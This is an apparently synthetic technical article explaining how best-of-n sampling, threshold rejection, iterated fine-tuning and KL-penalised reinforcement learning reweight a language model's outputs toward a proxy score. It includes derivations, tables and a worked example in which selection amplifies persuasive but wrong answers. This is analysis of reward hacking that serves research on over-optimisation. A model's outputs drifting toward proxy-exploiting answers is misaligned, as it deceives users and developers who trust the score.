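# Proxy exploitation by reweighting outputs the reference model already produces

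## Proxies, reference models and what it means to reweight outputs

Proxy exploitation by reweighting occurs when a language model's measured quality rises while its real quality falls, even though the model writes only things it could already have written. It can arise whenever developers cannot easily measure what they want (a correct proof, a helpful reply, working code) and rely on a computable score instead. Some outputs score higher than their real quality warrants. A procedure that favours high scores makes those outputs more frequent, and if it favours high scores strongly enough, those outputs replace better ones. The simplest such procedure is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the model, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the maxim from economics that a measure stops being a good one once people turn it into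 a target.

### The basic terms

Given a prompt and the text so far, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of a word) a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole output is the product of these next-token probabilities, as *Express Your Doubts* (2025) sets out. For a fixed prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over outputs, and running it draws an output from that distribution. The *reference model* is the model before any selection or updating. It includes the sampling settings, since changing the temperature, for instance, changes the distribution. High probability means that an output is typical of the text the model learned from, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) warns against treating it as a sign of correctness.

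The *proxy* is the computable score. It is often a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two outputs people would prefer. It can also be a test suite or the rate at which users click approval. *True quality* is what the developers want the proxy to measure. Experimenters can rarely observe it directly, so they use a stand-in, such as a program's check of a mathematics answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges.

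Raw proxy scores have arbitrary units, and a score of 2.3 may be excellent on one prompt and poor on another. An output's *proxy rank* is the share of the reference model's outputs for the same prompt that score lower, so an output with rank 0.96 scores higher than 96% of them. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) convert rewards this way in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* to make them comparable across prompts. The conversion doesn't change which output best-of-n picks, because that depends only on the order of the scores.

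An output's *weight* is its probability after selection divided by its probability under the reference model, so an output with weight 3 appears three times as often as before. This is unrelated to a neural network's weights, which are its parameters. The *KL divergence* is the average natural logarithm of the weight over the selected outputs, measured in nats. It serves as a distance from the reference model and is zero when there is no selection. If a filter keeps only one kind of output, which makes up 4% of the reference distribution, every remaining output has weight 25 and the KL divergence is ln 25, or about 3.2 nats.

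*Over-optimisation* is the range in which more selection raises the proxy score but lowers true quality. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses nearly the same test and adds that it misses exploits that raise the score while leaving quality unchanged.

### Why support is a poor test, and what to use instead

Reweighting means changing how often existing outputs appear without adding any that the reference model would not produce. This definition does not specify which outputs count as existing. Mathematicians would use the *support* of the distribution, the set of outputs with non-zero probability, and say that a method reweights if all its outputs are in the support.

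For language models this test excludes almost nothing. The last step in computing next-token probabilities is the softmax function, which exponentiates a raw number for each token and divides by the total. The exponential of a finite number is never zero. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that every finite output the generation rules permit therefore has positive probability, including ungrammatical text and gibberish. By the support test, a model that answered in plain English before training and answers only in Latin verse afterwards has merely reweighted its outputs. Some sampling settings do cut unlikely tokens to exactly zero, but the boundary of the support then depends on the setting and is a poor guide to what the model can do.

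Exact strings cause the opposite problem, because even an ordinary answer can have a tiny probability. If each token in a 200-token answer has a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of 2^−200, or roughly 6 × 10^−61, though it may be one of an enormous number of ways to say the same thing. So the question has to be about kinds of output, such as answers that reach the right result or answers that cite an invented source. Wu and colleagues do this for correct solutions by adding up the probability of every correct completion of a question.

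*Practical reach* is the set of kinds of output that a stated number of samples from the reference model would be likely to include. If a kind of output has probability p, the chance that n independent samples include it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 1/1,000, a thousand samples give a 63% chance and three thousand give 95%. A threshold of 1 in 1,000 therefore suits someone who can draw about a thousand samples, and drawing more justifies a lower threshold. The absence of a kind of output from the samples never proves that its probability is zero. Wu and colleagues calculate that 8,192 samples with no successes are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 1 in 2,700.

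With the threshold at 1 in 1,000, three cases come apart.

In the simplest case of reweighting, training makes an already common answer more common. Wu and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a version of it that had gone through long reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. On hard prime factorisation problems, the original model was right on 83% of single attempts and the trained model on all of them.

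Training can also make a rare output common. On a set of dice problems in the same study, the original model solved none in one attempt, 48% with 1,024 attempts at each, and all of them with 8,192. The trained model solved 18% in one attempt and all of them with only 32. A claim about which solutions a model can reach therefore means little unless it states the number of attempts allowed. These solutions were correct, but a rare trick that exploits a flaw in the scorer can become common in the same way. Nobody has to look for the trick, and the optimiser needs no representation of the flaw, because, as Wahi observes, keeping the high-scoring outputs is enough.

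The remaining case is an output that the reference model would never produce in practice. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) deliberately trained one summarisation model too hard against its reward model, until its KL divergence from the starting model reached 250. An average log-weight of 250 corresponds to a factor of more than 10^108. Best-of-n can raise an output's probability by a factor of at most n, so no feasible number of draws would produce that distribution. A large KL divergence alone is not conclusive, because a model that always recited the same ordinary 200-token answer from the example above would have a divergence of about 139 nats from its reference. But the summaries themselves had also changed, and the paper describes them as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, though still faithful to the rough gist of the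 post. Unlike the first two cases, this sort of failure falls outside reweighting.

### An example with three kinds of answer

Suppose a model's answers to some question are correct 60% of the time, plainly wrong 36% and persuasive but wrong 4%. The proxy ranks persuasive wrong answers highest, correct answers next and plainly wrong answers lowest. The plainly wrong answers then occupy proxy ranks from 0 to 0.36, the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.96, and the persuasive wrong ones from 0.96 to 1.

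Best-of-n returns a correct answer when the n draws include no persuasive wrong answer and at least one correct one. The chance of drawing no persuasive wrong answer is 0.96^n. That figure includes the unlucky batches in which every draw is plainly wrong, which have probability 0.36^n. Subtracting them leaves the share of correct answers:

0.96^n − 0.36^n

The same subtraction works for any ranked list of outputs, and Wahi uses it to compute best-of-n exactly for a list of five. With three kinds of answer, it gives these shares, rounded to two decimal places. The last column is the average proxy rank of the returned answer, which is n/(n + 1) if no two outputs have the same score.

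| n | Correct | Persuasive but wrong | Plainly wrong | Average proxy rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

The first few draws get rid of plainly wrong answers, as the developer hoped, and accuracy rises from 60% to 84%. By then few plainly wrong answers remain, and further draws mostly turn up a persuasive wrong one. From n = 13 onwards, the selected answer is less likely to be correct than a single answer taken at random. The proxy rank rises throughout, because adding draws can never lower the best score in a batch.

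The reference model already produces every answer in the bottom row. Persuasive wrong answers make up 1 in 25 of its outputs, which is common enough to find easily with a practical number of samples. At n = 64, they have a weight of about 23 and the correct answers have a weight of about 0.12. These weights account for nearly all of the change.

The proxy would probably satisfy a developer who checked it on random pairs of one correct and one wrong answer from the reference model. It scores the correct answer higher in 90% of such pairs, because nine in ten of the wrong answers are the plain kind. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that a learned reward can be close to the truth on outputs typical of the reference model and far from it on outputs typical of best-of-n. Here, the result depends on which answers the proxy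 ranks highest. If it ranked the persuasive wrong answers below the correct ones, the correct share would be 1 − 0.4^n, which is already 0.94 at n = 3 and never falls as n grows. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) generalises this by comparing the highest-scoring correct answers with the highest-scoring incorrect ones.

The table's percentages are invented, and they show an earlier and larger decline than many real proxies produce. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) looked for such declines in public collections of 32 answers per prompt, covering five tasks and a range of learned reward models. They found few, all in code generation. Collections of that size cannot rule out a decline at larger n, but the results are evidence against treating the table's bottom row as the normal outcome of best-of-n.

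### Where the subject came from

Best-of-n was first used in this literature largely to test proxy scores. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts, then tested how well various automatic scores tracked human preference when optimised. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post, selected the best one according to each score, and had people judge the results. When they selected by ROUGE, an older metric based on word overlap with a human-written summary, human preference peaked at a smaller n and a much lower level than when they selected by their reward models. They chose best-of-n because it is simple and because rescaling a score does not change which summary is selected. A footnote gave the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model as log n − (n − 1)/n.

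The same paper includes an early over-optimisation curve, produced by reinforcement learning against an earlier reward model. Light training improved the summaries, according to human labellers. Heavier training made them worse while the predicted preference kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

A year later, a working system used best-of-n as its main method. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser, then sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one that a reward model ranked highest. They called this rejection sampling, a term that also refers to a different procedure. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its unselected answers 68% of the time. The figure for reinforcement learning against the same reward model was 58%, and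 combining the two methods added little to selection alone. Nakano and colleagues suspected that the reward model was easy to over-optimise, especially by reinforcement learning, but they also offered other explanations, including that 64 attempts let the model visit many more websites.

In April 2022 Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao set out the mathematics in "Measuring Goodhart's law", a post for OpenAI. They separated two quantities that earlier work had tended to report together, with little theory: the average true quality of the selected outputs, which measures how well the optimisation went, and the KL divergence from the reference model, which measures how much optimisation there was. They also showed how to estimate both from a single pool of samples, by considering every possible batch of size n within the pool instead of running best-of-n again for each n. They reported that in settings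 such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could usually reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples per prompt to reach the same divergence.

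## Best-of-n sampling and its exact distance from the reference model

The figure of 60,000 samples for 10 nats comes from a short calculation whose only assumption about the model, prompt and proxy is that no two draws receive the same score. Language models never satisfy this assumption exactly and sometimes violate it badly, but the case without ties is the simplest, and the other cases build on it.

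### The distribution of the selected output

If no two outputs have the same proxy score, a fraction u of the reference model's outputs have a proxy rank below u. The rank of a single draw is therefore uniform between 0 and 1, however the raw scores are distributed.

Best-of-n returns the draw with the highest rank. That rank is below u only if all n draws rank below u, and because the draws are independent, this happens with probability u^n. Differentiating gives the probability density of the returned output's rank:

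n·u^(n−1)

The density n·u^(n−1) is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the frequency of outputs at rank u, because the reference model puts probability du on a thin band of ranks of width du and best-of-n puts n·u^(n−1)·du on it. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) states the result in this form.

With two draws, an output at rank u has weight 2u. The top-ranked outputs double in frequency, the median output stays as common as before, and outputs near the bottom almost disappear. With 16 draws the weight is 16u^15, which equals 1 at a rank of about 0.83, so outputs above that rank become more common and the rest become rarer. The best output becomes only 16 times as common, while the median output becomes 2,048 times rarer.

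The weight is largest at u = 1, where it equals n. This upper bound also has a simpler proof that works for any proxy, with or without ties. Best-of-n can return a given kind of output only if at least one of the n draws is of that kind, and the probability of this is at most n times the probability that a single draw is. If one output in a million uses some trick, best-of-1,000 returns an output that uses it with probability at most one in a thousand, however highly the proxy scores it.

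### From the weight to the KL divergence

The KL divergence is the average log-weight of the selected outputs. The log of n·u^(n−1) is log n + (n − 1)·log u, so the only missing piece is the average of log u under selection. The selected rank is below u with probability u^n, which means that the n-th power of the selected rank is itself uniform between 0 and 1. The natural logarithm of a uniform number averages −1, so log u averages −1/n, and

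KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, obtains the same expression by integrating n·u^(n−1)·log(n·u^(n−1)) from 0 to 1.

A filter that kept exactly the top 1/n of outputs would have a KL divergence of log n. The divergence of best-of-n is almost one nat lower when n is large, because in some batches even the best draw is outside the top 1/n. Each further nat multiplies the number of draws by about 2.7. Reaching 10 nats takes about e^11 draws, the 60,000 quoted above, and 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion. OpenAI's 2022 post calls this logarithmic growth the main limitation of best-of-n, since it makes the method suitable only for small amounts of optimisation.

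### Chi-squared divergence and total variation distance

KL divergence averages logarithms, so it plays down very large weights. The chi-squared divergence does not. It is the variance of the weight over the reference model's outputs, or equivalently the average of (weight − 1)². The average squared weight is n²/(2n − 1), and subtracting 1 gives

chi-squared = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1)

For large n, the chi-squared divergence is close to n/2. One plus the divergence is the average weight of a selected output, so an output that best-of-16 returns is on average about 8.3 times as likely as it was under the reference model.

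Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of outputs. For best-of-n, the set with the largest gap contains every output whose weight is below 1. These are the outputs that rank below u* = n^(−1/(n−1)). The reference model gives them probability u* and best-of-n gives them (u*)^n, so

total variation = u* − (u*)^n

At n = 16, the outputs that best-of-n sampling makes less likely account for 83% of the reference model's outputs and 5% of the selected ones, a gap of 78 percentage points. Selection can't change the frequency of any yes-or-no property of outputs, such as being correct or containing a citation, by more than that.

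| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.29 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 7.26 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 31.3 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 | 0.99 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 30,000 | 1.00 |

The three measures give different impressions of how far best-of-n is from the reference model. Best-of-64 is already most of the way to the maximum total variation distance of 1, but its KL divergence is less than a third of that of best-of-60,000.

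Mroueh also gives the KL divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the reference model's outputs instead of the selected ones, as n − 1 − log n. At n = 16 this is 12.2 nats, against 1.84 in the usual direction, because it measures how much selection suppresses ordinary outputs. A KL figure for best-of-n is therefore hard to interpret unless its direction is stated.

### Ties make the true distance smaller

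Ties can occur when a coarse proxy gives many different outputs the same score, as a test suite does when it reports only pass or fail. They can also occur when the same output appears twice in a batch, which is always possible because a language model gives each individual output some probability. For this reason, OpenAI's post says the formula holds only if the distribution has no point masses, meaning no single outcome has positive probability.

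In both cases a block of the reference distribution shares one score, and the block occupies a stretch of the ranking from a to b instead of a single point. Best-of-n returns something from the block when all n draws score no higher than the block but not all of them score lower. That has probability b^n − a^n. If the method chooses at random among tied draws, every output in the block has the weight

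(b^n − a^n)/(b − a)

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, write this weight as a sum of n terms, each between 0 and 1, which confirms that ties cannot push it above n. The weight is also the average of n·u^(n−1) over u from a to b. This averaging evens out the weights, which can lower the KL divergence but cannot raise it.

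For years researchers, including Stiennon and colleagues, used log n − (n − 1)/n as if it were exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that the formula is only an upper bound when the model has finitely many outputs and the proxy scores each one differently. Responding to an earlier version of that paper, Mroueh extended the bound to proxies that give different outputs the same score. He also showed that the formula is exact when there are infinitely many outputs, each with its own score, and the scores have a continuous and strictly increasing distribution function.

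Beirami and colleagues illustrate the formula's failure with a model that has only two outputs, each with probability one half, and a proxy that prefers the second. Best-of-n returns the first output only when all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. As n grows, the second output's probability approaches 1 and its weight approaches 2. The KL divergence approaches log 2, about 0.69 nats, and never exceeds it, but the formula gives 10 nats at n = 60,000.

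The same thing happens on a larger scale in the three-answer example from the previous section, if the proxy gives each kind of answer a single score. At n = 16, when almost no plainly wrong answers are left, the shares of correct and persuasive wrong answers give a KL divergence of

0.52·log(0.52/0.60) + 0.48·log(0.48/0.04) ≈ 1.12 nats

The formula gives 1.84, which would be correct if the proxy instead ranked the individual answers within each kind, with no ties and no repeated answers. The extra 0.72 nats would then come from shifts in probability within the three kinds, such as favoring one correct answer over another, and these would not affect accuracy. A good deal of the KL divergence between distributions over whole outputs can therefore come from changes that don't affect the property of interest.

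A coarse proxy also limits how far best-of-n can move from the reference model. Once the batch contains an output with the top score, further draws cannot raise the score, so the KL divergence cannot exceed the log of one over the share of the reference model's outputs with that score. If a quarter of a model's programs pass a test suite, the KL divergence of best-of-n against that suite stays below log 4, or 1.39 nats, for every n.

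### How large the error is in practice

Beirami and colleagues show that when every output has a different score, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. This error is negligible for long answers. If no output has a probability above one in a million, it is below 0.0005 nats at n = 16. When a coarse proxy gives several outputs the same score, δ must instead be the total probability of the most likely group of tied outputs, which can be substantial.

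Beirami and colleagues tested Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on four prompts they chose from a public instruction dataset, using two separate proxies, the log-probability of the response and its brevity. The formula was loose even at n of about 20 for prompts whose responses varied little, such as a question about the capital of France. If a model gives one particular wording 80% of the time and the proxy ranks that wording highest, the true divergence is at most log(1/0.8), about 0.22 nats, for any n.

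The error also affects published comparisons of best-of-n with other methods. Papers often plot reward or win rate against KL divergence, and those that use the formula place best-of-n too far from the reference model. Beirami and colleagues note that the true trade-off for best-of-n is at least as good as it appears in those plots.

They also propose an estimator that uses the probability, ε, of the output that best-of-n actually returned. Let q = 1 − (1 − ε)^n, the chance that an output of that probability appears at least once among n draws. The estimate is

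q·log(q/ε) + (1 − q)·[log n + (n − 1)·log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n]

This is the exact KL divergence for an idealised model whose highest-scoring output has probability ε and whose other outputs are so numerous and individually rare that none ever repeats. In practice nobody knows which output scores highest overall, so the estimator uses the returned one in its place. When ε is far below 1/n the estimate is close to the usual formula, and when ε is far above 1/n it is close to log(1/ε). In the two-output example ε is always one half, and the estimate follows the true value much more closely than the formula does:

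| n | True KL (nats) | Estimate | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 3.17 |

The estimate never exceeds the formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimate's average is never below the true divergence. They have no proof, but tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests produced no counterexample.

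The estimate from a single run can be far off, though. Suppose the three-answer model had only three possible outputs, one of each kind. At n = 16, the estimator would give 0.51 nats if the correct answer were selected and 1.83 if the persuasive wrong one were. Only the average over many runs, about 1.14, is close to the true 1.12. The estimator also corrects only for repeats of the same output, not for different outputs with the same proxy score. If each kind covered billions of differently worded answers with the same score, ε would be tiny and the estimate would return to 1.84, although the true figure would still be 1.12. Setting ε to the total probability of all outputs tied at the selected score fixes this.

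### The win rate against the reference model

Developers often report a win rate, the probability that a selected output beats a fresh output from the reference model, with a tie counting as half a win. Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate of best-of-n is at most n/(n + 1) when the proxy score determines the winner. The proof idea is to draw n + 1 outputs, set one aside at random as the reference model's entry, and let best-of-n choose from the rest. Without ties, the entry set aside scores highest with probability 1/(n + 1), and otherwise best-of-n wins. Ties can only lower the win rate. In the two-output example, the win rate approaches 0.75 as n grows, because best-of-n almost always returns the better output and the reference model matches it half the time.

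Without ties, the win rate equals the average proxy rank of the selected output, so it has little room to grow after the first few dozen draws. Going from 64 draws to 1,000 raises the win rate from 98.5% to 99.9%, while the KL divergence rises from 3.17 to 5.91 nats. According to a formula from Jacobson and colleagues, if the best output so far has rank u, n more draws raise the best rank by an average of n/(n + 1) − u + u^(n+1)/(n + 1). Sixteen more draws add about 0.05 when the best rank so far is 0.90, and about 0.003 when it is 0.98.

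All of this concerns the proxy's own scores. By the reward model's scores, WebGPT's best-of-64 answers should have beaten unselected answers up to 98.5% of the time, but people preferred them only 68% of the time. The reward model's errors account for some of that difference. Disagreement among human judges presumably accounts for some too, since even answers chosen by a perfect proxy would not win every comparison.

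### Measuring quality at every n from one pool

Assessing best-of-64 directly uses up 64 outputs for each winner. The single-pool estimate mentioned in the previous section avoids this, and Nakano and colleagues derive it in an appendix to *WebGPT*. They sort a pool of N answers to a question by proxy score, from lowest to highest, and consider every possible batch of n. The answer in position i wins a batch when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. Its share of wins is therefore

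C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying each answer's true quality by its share of wins and adding up the results gives the estimate. It is unbiased, because each batch from the pool is a fair sample of n draws, and the same pool serves for every n up to N.

Suppose a pool holds five answers that are, from the lowest proxy score to the highest, wrong, wrong, right, right and wrong. A random answer is right 40% of the time. Of the ten possible pairs, the third answer has the higher score in two and the fourth in three, so best-of-2 is right 50% of the time. The same method gives 40% for best-of-3, 20% for best-of-4 and zero for best-of-5. Five assessed answers are enough to show accuracy rising and then falling as n grows, though a real estimate would average such curves over many questions.

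These shares are another form of the earlier weight. The top answer's share is n/N, which is n times its share in a random draw, 1/N. For a large pool, the other shares are close to n·u^(n−1)/N, where u is the answer's proxy rank. To estimate u without bias, Jacobson and colleagues, who worked with pools of 960, divide the answer's position by 961.

The estimate becomes less precise as n approaches N, and at n = N it depends on a single answer for each prompt. If quality varies independently of proxy rank, a pool of N answers gives about the same precision as N(2n − 1)/n² independently selected answers. This formula follows from the average squared weight used in the chi-squared divergence. By this formula, a pool of 960 is equivalent to about 116 selected answers at n = 16 and fewer than 8 at n = 256.

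Assessing the true quality of every answer in a pool is often too expensive. Schweisthal and colleagues consider the case where each prompt has only one answer of known quality and a pool of unassessed answers scored by the proxy. They use the pool to estimate the assessed answer's weight, multiply its quality by that weight, and average over prompts. In one of their synthetic tests, the method's 95% confidence interval was almost four times as wide at n = 256 as at n = 8. A refined version adds a model's predictions of quality and uses the assessed answers to correct their errors. In the same test, it was much more precise at n = 8 but no better at n = 256. On real mathematics problems, however, it produced narrower intervals at n = 256.

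The pooled method needs a quality measure that is separate from the proxy. Nakano and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on different data. Its predictions matched human preferences well up to n = 64, but they expected the predictions to become too high at larger n, as selection began to exploit errors that the two reward models shared.

With the proxy's own scores, the same sorted-pool weights instead give an unbiased estimate of the highest proxy score among k draws (*Pass@K Policy Optimization*, 2025). But if the scores are noisy, as when a language model judge gives the same answer different marks on different occasions, the highest score partly reflects luck and overstates what the winner would get on a second marking. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, study a fixed table with K independent marks for each candidate. They prove that if the selection rule uses all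 K marks, no single estimator based on the table alone can be unbiased for every set of mark distributions. Holding back at least one mark from selection, or marking the winner once more, makes an unbiased estimate possible.

### The same distance for good and bad proxies

The formula log n − (n − 1)/n depends only on n, so at n = 16 the KL divergence is 1.84 nats for both a flawless proxy and a harmful one, provided neither produces ties. In the three-answer example, moving the persuasive wrong answers from the top of the ranking to below the correct ones raises accuracy from 52% to almost 100% without changing the KL divergence. If a proxy scored each answer by a fixed but arbitrary function of its text, such as a checksum, the divergence would still be 1.84 nats, and average quality would probably hardly change.

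With ties, the KL divergence also depends on the sizes of the tied blocks, but still not on the quality of the answers in them. Moving all the probability onto the top-scoring 4% of answers gives the same KL divergence whether those answers are the best the model can write or the most deceptive. The other divergences have the same limitation, because they too are calculated from the weights alone.

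For this reason, *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) qualifies earlier results showing that best-of-n makes nearly optimal use of a given KL divergence. Those results concern the reward used for selection, and the method's value depends critically on how good that reward is. Schweisthal and colleagues show how this reward can diverge from accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 test questions. As n grew, the selected answers' average score from an open-source reward model kept rising, while their accuracy peaked and then fell.

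## Rejection sampling, repeated rounds and mild reinforcement learning

Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, so it has to generate and score n outputs for every request. Training can build the selection into the model instead. Developers can fine-tune the model on outputs that scored well, or use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring outputs more probable.

### Keeping everything above a threshold

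Threshold rejection draws outputs one at a time and discards any that score below a fixed level. If the threshold keeps the top fraction a of the reference model's outputs, every kept output has weight 1/a and every other output has weight zero. The log-weight is the same for all the outputs that remain, so

KL = log(1/a)

Wu and colleagues prove that no distribution confined to the kept outputs can be closer to the reference model than this.

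Keeping the top quarter therefore gives a KL divergence of log 4, or 1.39 nats. The kept outputs have proxy ranks spread evenly from 0.75 to 1, with an average of 0.875, and finding one takes four draws on average. Best-of-4 also uses four draws and has the same maximum weight, 4, but its KL divergence is 0.64 nats and its average rank is 0.80. Both are lower because in 32% of batches all four draws fall below the top quarter.

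| Method | Average draws per output | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40% | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Top quarter | 4 | 1.39 | 0.875 |
| Best-of-7 | 7 | 1.09 | 0.875 |

Threshold rejection thus needs fewer draws to reach a given average rank, and best-of-n needs fewer nats.

In practice the threshold is often a raw score or a passed test, so the fraction of outputs kept varies by prompt. A prompt on which 80% of outputs pass contributes 0.22 nats, while one on which 1% pass contributes 4.6. If both prompts are sampled equally often, the easy one also supplies 80 times as many kept outputs, so the training set consists mostly of outputs from easy prompts unless the developers limit the number kept per prompt.

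### Fine-tuning on the kept outputs

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to raise the probability of the outputs in a training set. With unlimited kept outputs and a flexible enough model, the training loss is lowest when the model reproduces the selected distribution exactly. The new model then produces in one draw what previously took four, and its KL divergence from the reference model equals the value calculated above.

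In practice the fit is not exact, and a model trained on too few kept outputs may memorise them. If it recited only a single answer, like the 200-token one described earlier, it would be 139 nats from its reference, and selection would account for only 1.39 of those nats.

An imperfect fit can also add text that the reference model would not produce. The training loss rises steeply when the model gives a kept output a very low probability, but other text affects the loss only by taking probability away from the kept outputs. Suppose 99% of a fine-tuned model's outputs are distributed exactly like the top quarter, and the other 1% are of a kind that has become about 10^20 times more likely. The KL divergence from the reference model is then about 1.82 nats, compared with 1.39 for an exact fit. Selection alone could not produce that 1%, because it can raise an output's probability by at most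 a factor of 4.

### Repeated rounds

Developers can repeat the cycle by sampling from the newly trained model, selecting again and fine-tuning again. If every fit is exact and the proxy never changes, k rounds of best-of-n give the same distribution as a single round of best-of-n^k. After one round, an output's rank among the original model's outputs is below u with probability u^n. In the second round, the selected output ranks below u only if all n draws from the new model do, which has probability (u^n)^n = u^(n²). After k rounds, the probability is u^(n^k).

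The table follows four rounds of best-of-4. The last column applies them to the earlier example with three kinds of answer.

| Rounds | Equivalent single selection | KL from the previous model | KL from the original model | Average proxy rank | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.800 | 83% |
| 2 | Best-of-16 | 0.64 | 1.84 | 0.941 | 52% |
| 3 | Best-of-64 | 0.64 | 3.17 | 0.985 | 7% |
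| 4 | Best-of-256 | 0.64 | 4.55 | 0.996 | 0% |

Each round moves the model 0.64 nats from its predecessor, because it repeats the same operation on a new starting distribution. A developer who compared each model only with the previous one, and allowed up to one nat per round, would approve all four rounds, even though the final model is 4.55 nats from the original.

Adding up the four steps gives 2.55 nats, which is still lower than the KL divergence from the original model. That divergence averages the summed log-weights of all four rounds over the final model's outputs, which had unusually large weights in the earlier rounds too. The first round's log-weight averages 0.64 over the outputs of the model that round produced, but 1.37 over the final model's outputs. Threshold rejection doesn't have this discrepancy, because all kept outputs have the same weight. Four rounds of keeping the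 top quarter give a KL divergence of exactly 4 × 1.39, or 5.55 nats.

Repeated training achieves strong selection with few draws. Each training example takes four draws per round, whereas matching four rounds of selection by sampling from the original model would take 256. Ten rounds of best-of-4 would match best-of-1,048,576.

The calculation no longer applies if the developers retrain the proxy between rounds, because the ranking then changes. It also assumes that rare outputs appear in the training data. Suppose a trick that works on every prompt occurs in one output in a million. Four draws on each of 100,000 prompts have about a 33% chance of including it at least once. Later rounds can make the trick more common if it appears in the sample. Otherwise, a model fitted exactly to that finite sample would never produce it.

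### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning usually works with the average proxy score directly. To keep the model from moving too far, developers often subtract a penalty of β for each nat of KL divergence from the reference model. Write p(y) for the reference probability of output y, r(y) for its proxy score and q(y) for its new probability. The quantity to maximise is

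J(q) = Σ q(y)·r(y) − β·Σ q(y)·log(q(y)/p(y))

The best possible distribution multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the score divided by β:

q*(y) = p(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z

Here Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that q* is the optimum, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β·log(q*(y)/p(y)) + β·log Z. Putting this into J(q) leaves

J(q) = β·log Z − β·KL(q‖q*)

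where the last term is the KL divergence of q from q*. The first term does not depend on q. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals q*, so no other distribution does as well.

The weight of an output is therefore exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Unlike the best-of-n weight, it depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order, and rescaling the proxy has the same effect as changing β. An output with zero reference probability still has zero probability afterwards.

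The derivation also shows that q* has the smallest KL divergence of any distribution with the same average score. If the score is the proxy rank itself, q* reaches an average of 0.80 with a KL divergence of 0.62 nats. Best-of-4 reaches the same average with 0.64 nats, and keeping the top 40% reaches it with 0.92 nats.

For small updates there is a simpler formula. Let λ = 1/β, so that a larger λ means stronger optimisation, and let Var be the variance of the proxy score over the reference model's outputs. The KL divergence is λ times the new average score, minus log Z. For small λ, the new average is close to the old average plus λ·Var, and log Z is close to λ times the old average plus ½λ²·Var. Subtracting gives

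KL ≈ ½λ²·Var(proxy)

The average score rises by about λ·Var, while the KL divergence rises in proportion to λ². Raising the average score by a tenth of a standard deviation increases the KL divergence by about 0.005 nats, and raising it by half a standard deviation increases it by about 0.125 nats.

If the proxy in the three-answer example scores plainly wrong answers 0, correct answers 1 and persuasive wrong answers 2, the variance is 0.298.

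| λ = 1/β | Correct | Persuasive but wrong | Exact KL (nats) | ½λ²·Var |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 7% | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 71% | 13% | 0.145 | 0.149 |
| 2 | 64% | 31% | 0.580 | 0.595 |
| 4 | 22% | 78% | 2.09 | 2.38 |

A KL penalty limits total drift only if it is measured against the original model. According to Wu and colleagues, ProRL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model behind the earlier dice example, was trained with a KL penalty whose reference model was periodically reset. Each reset returns the penalty to zero, so drift can accumulate as it does over rounds of selection.

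### How a parameter update differs from selection

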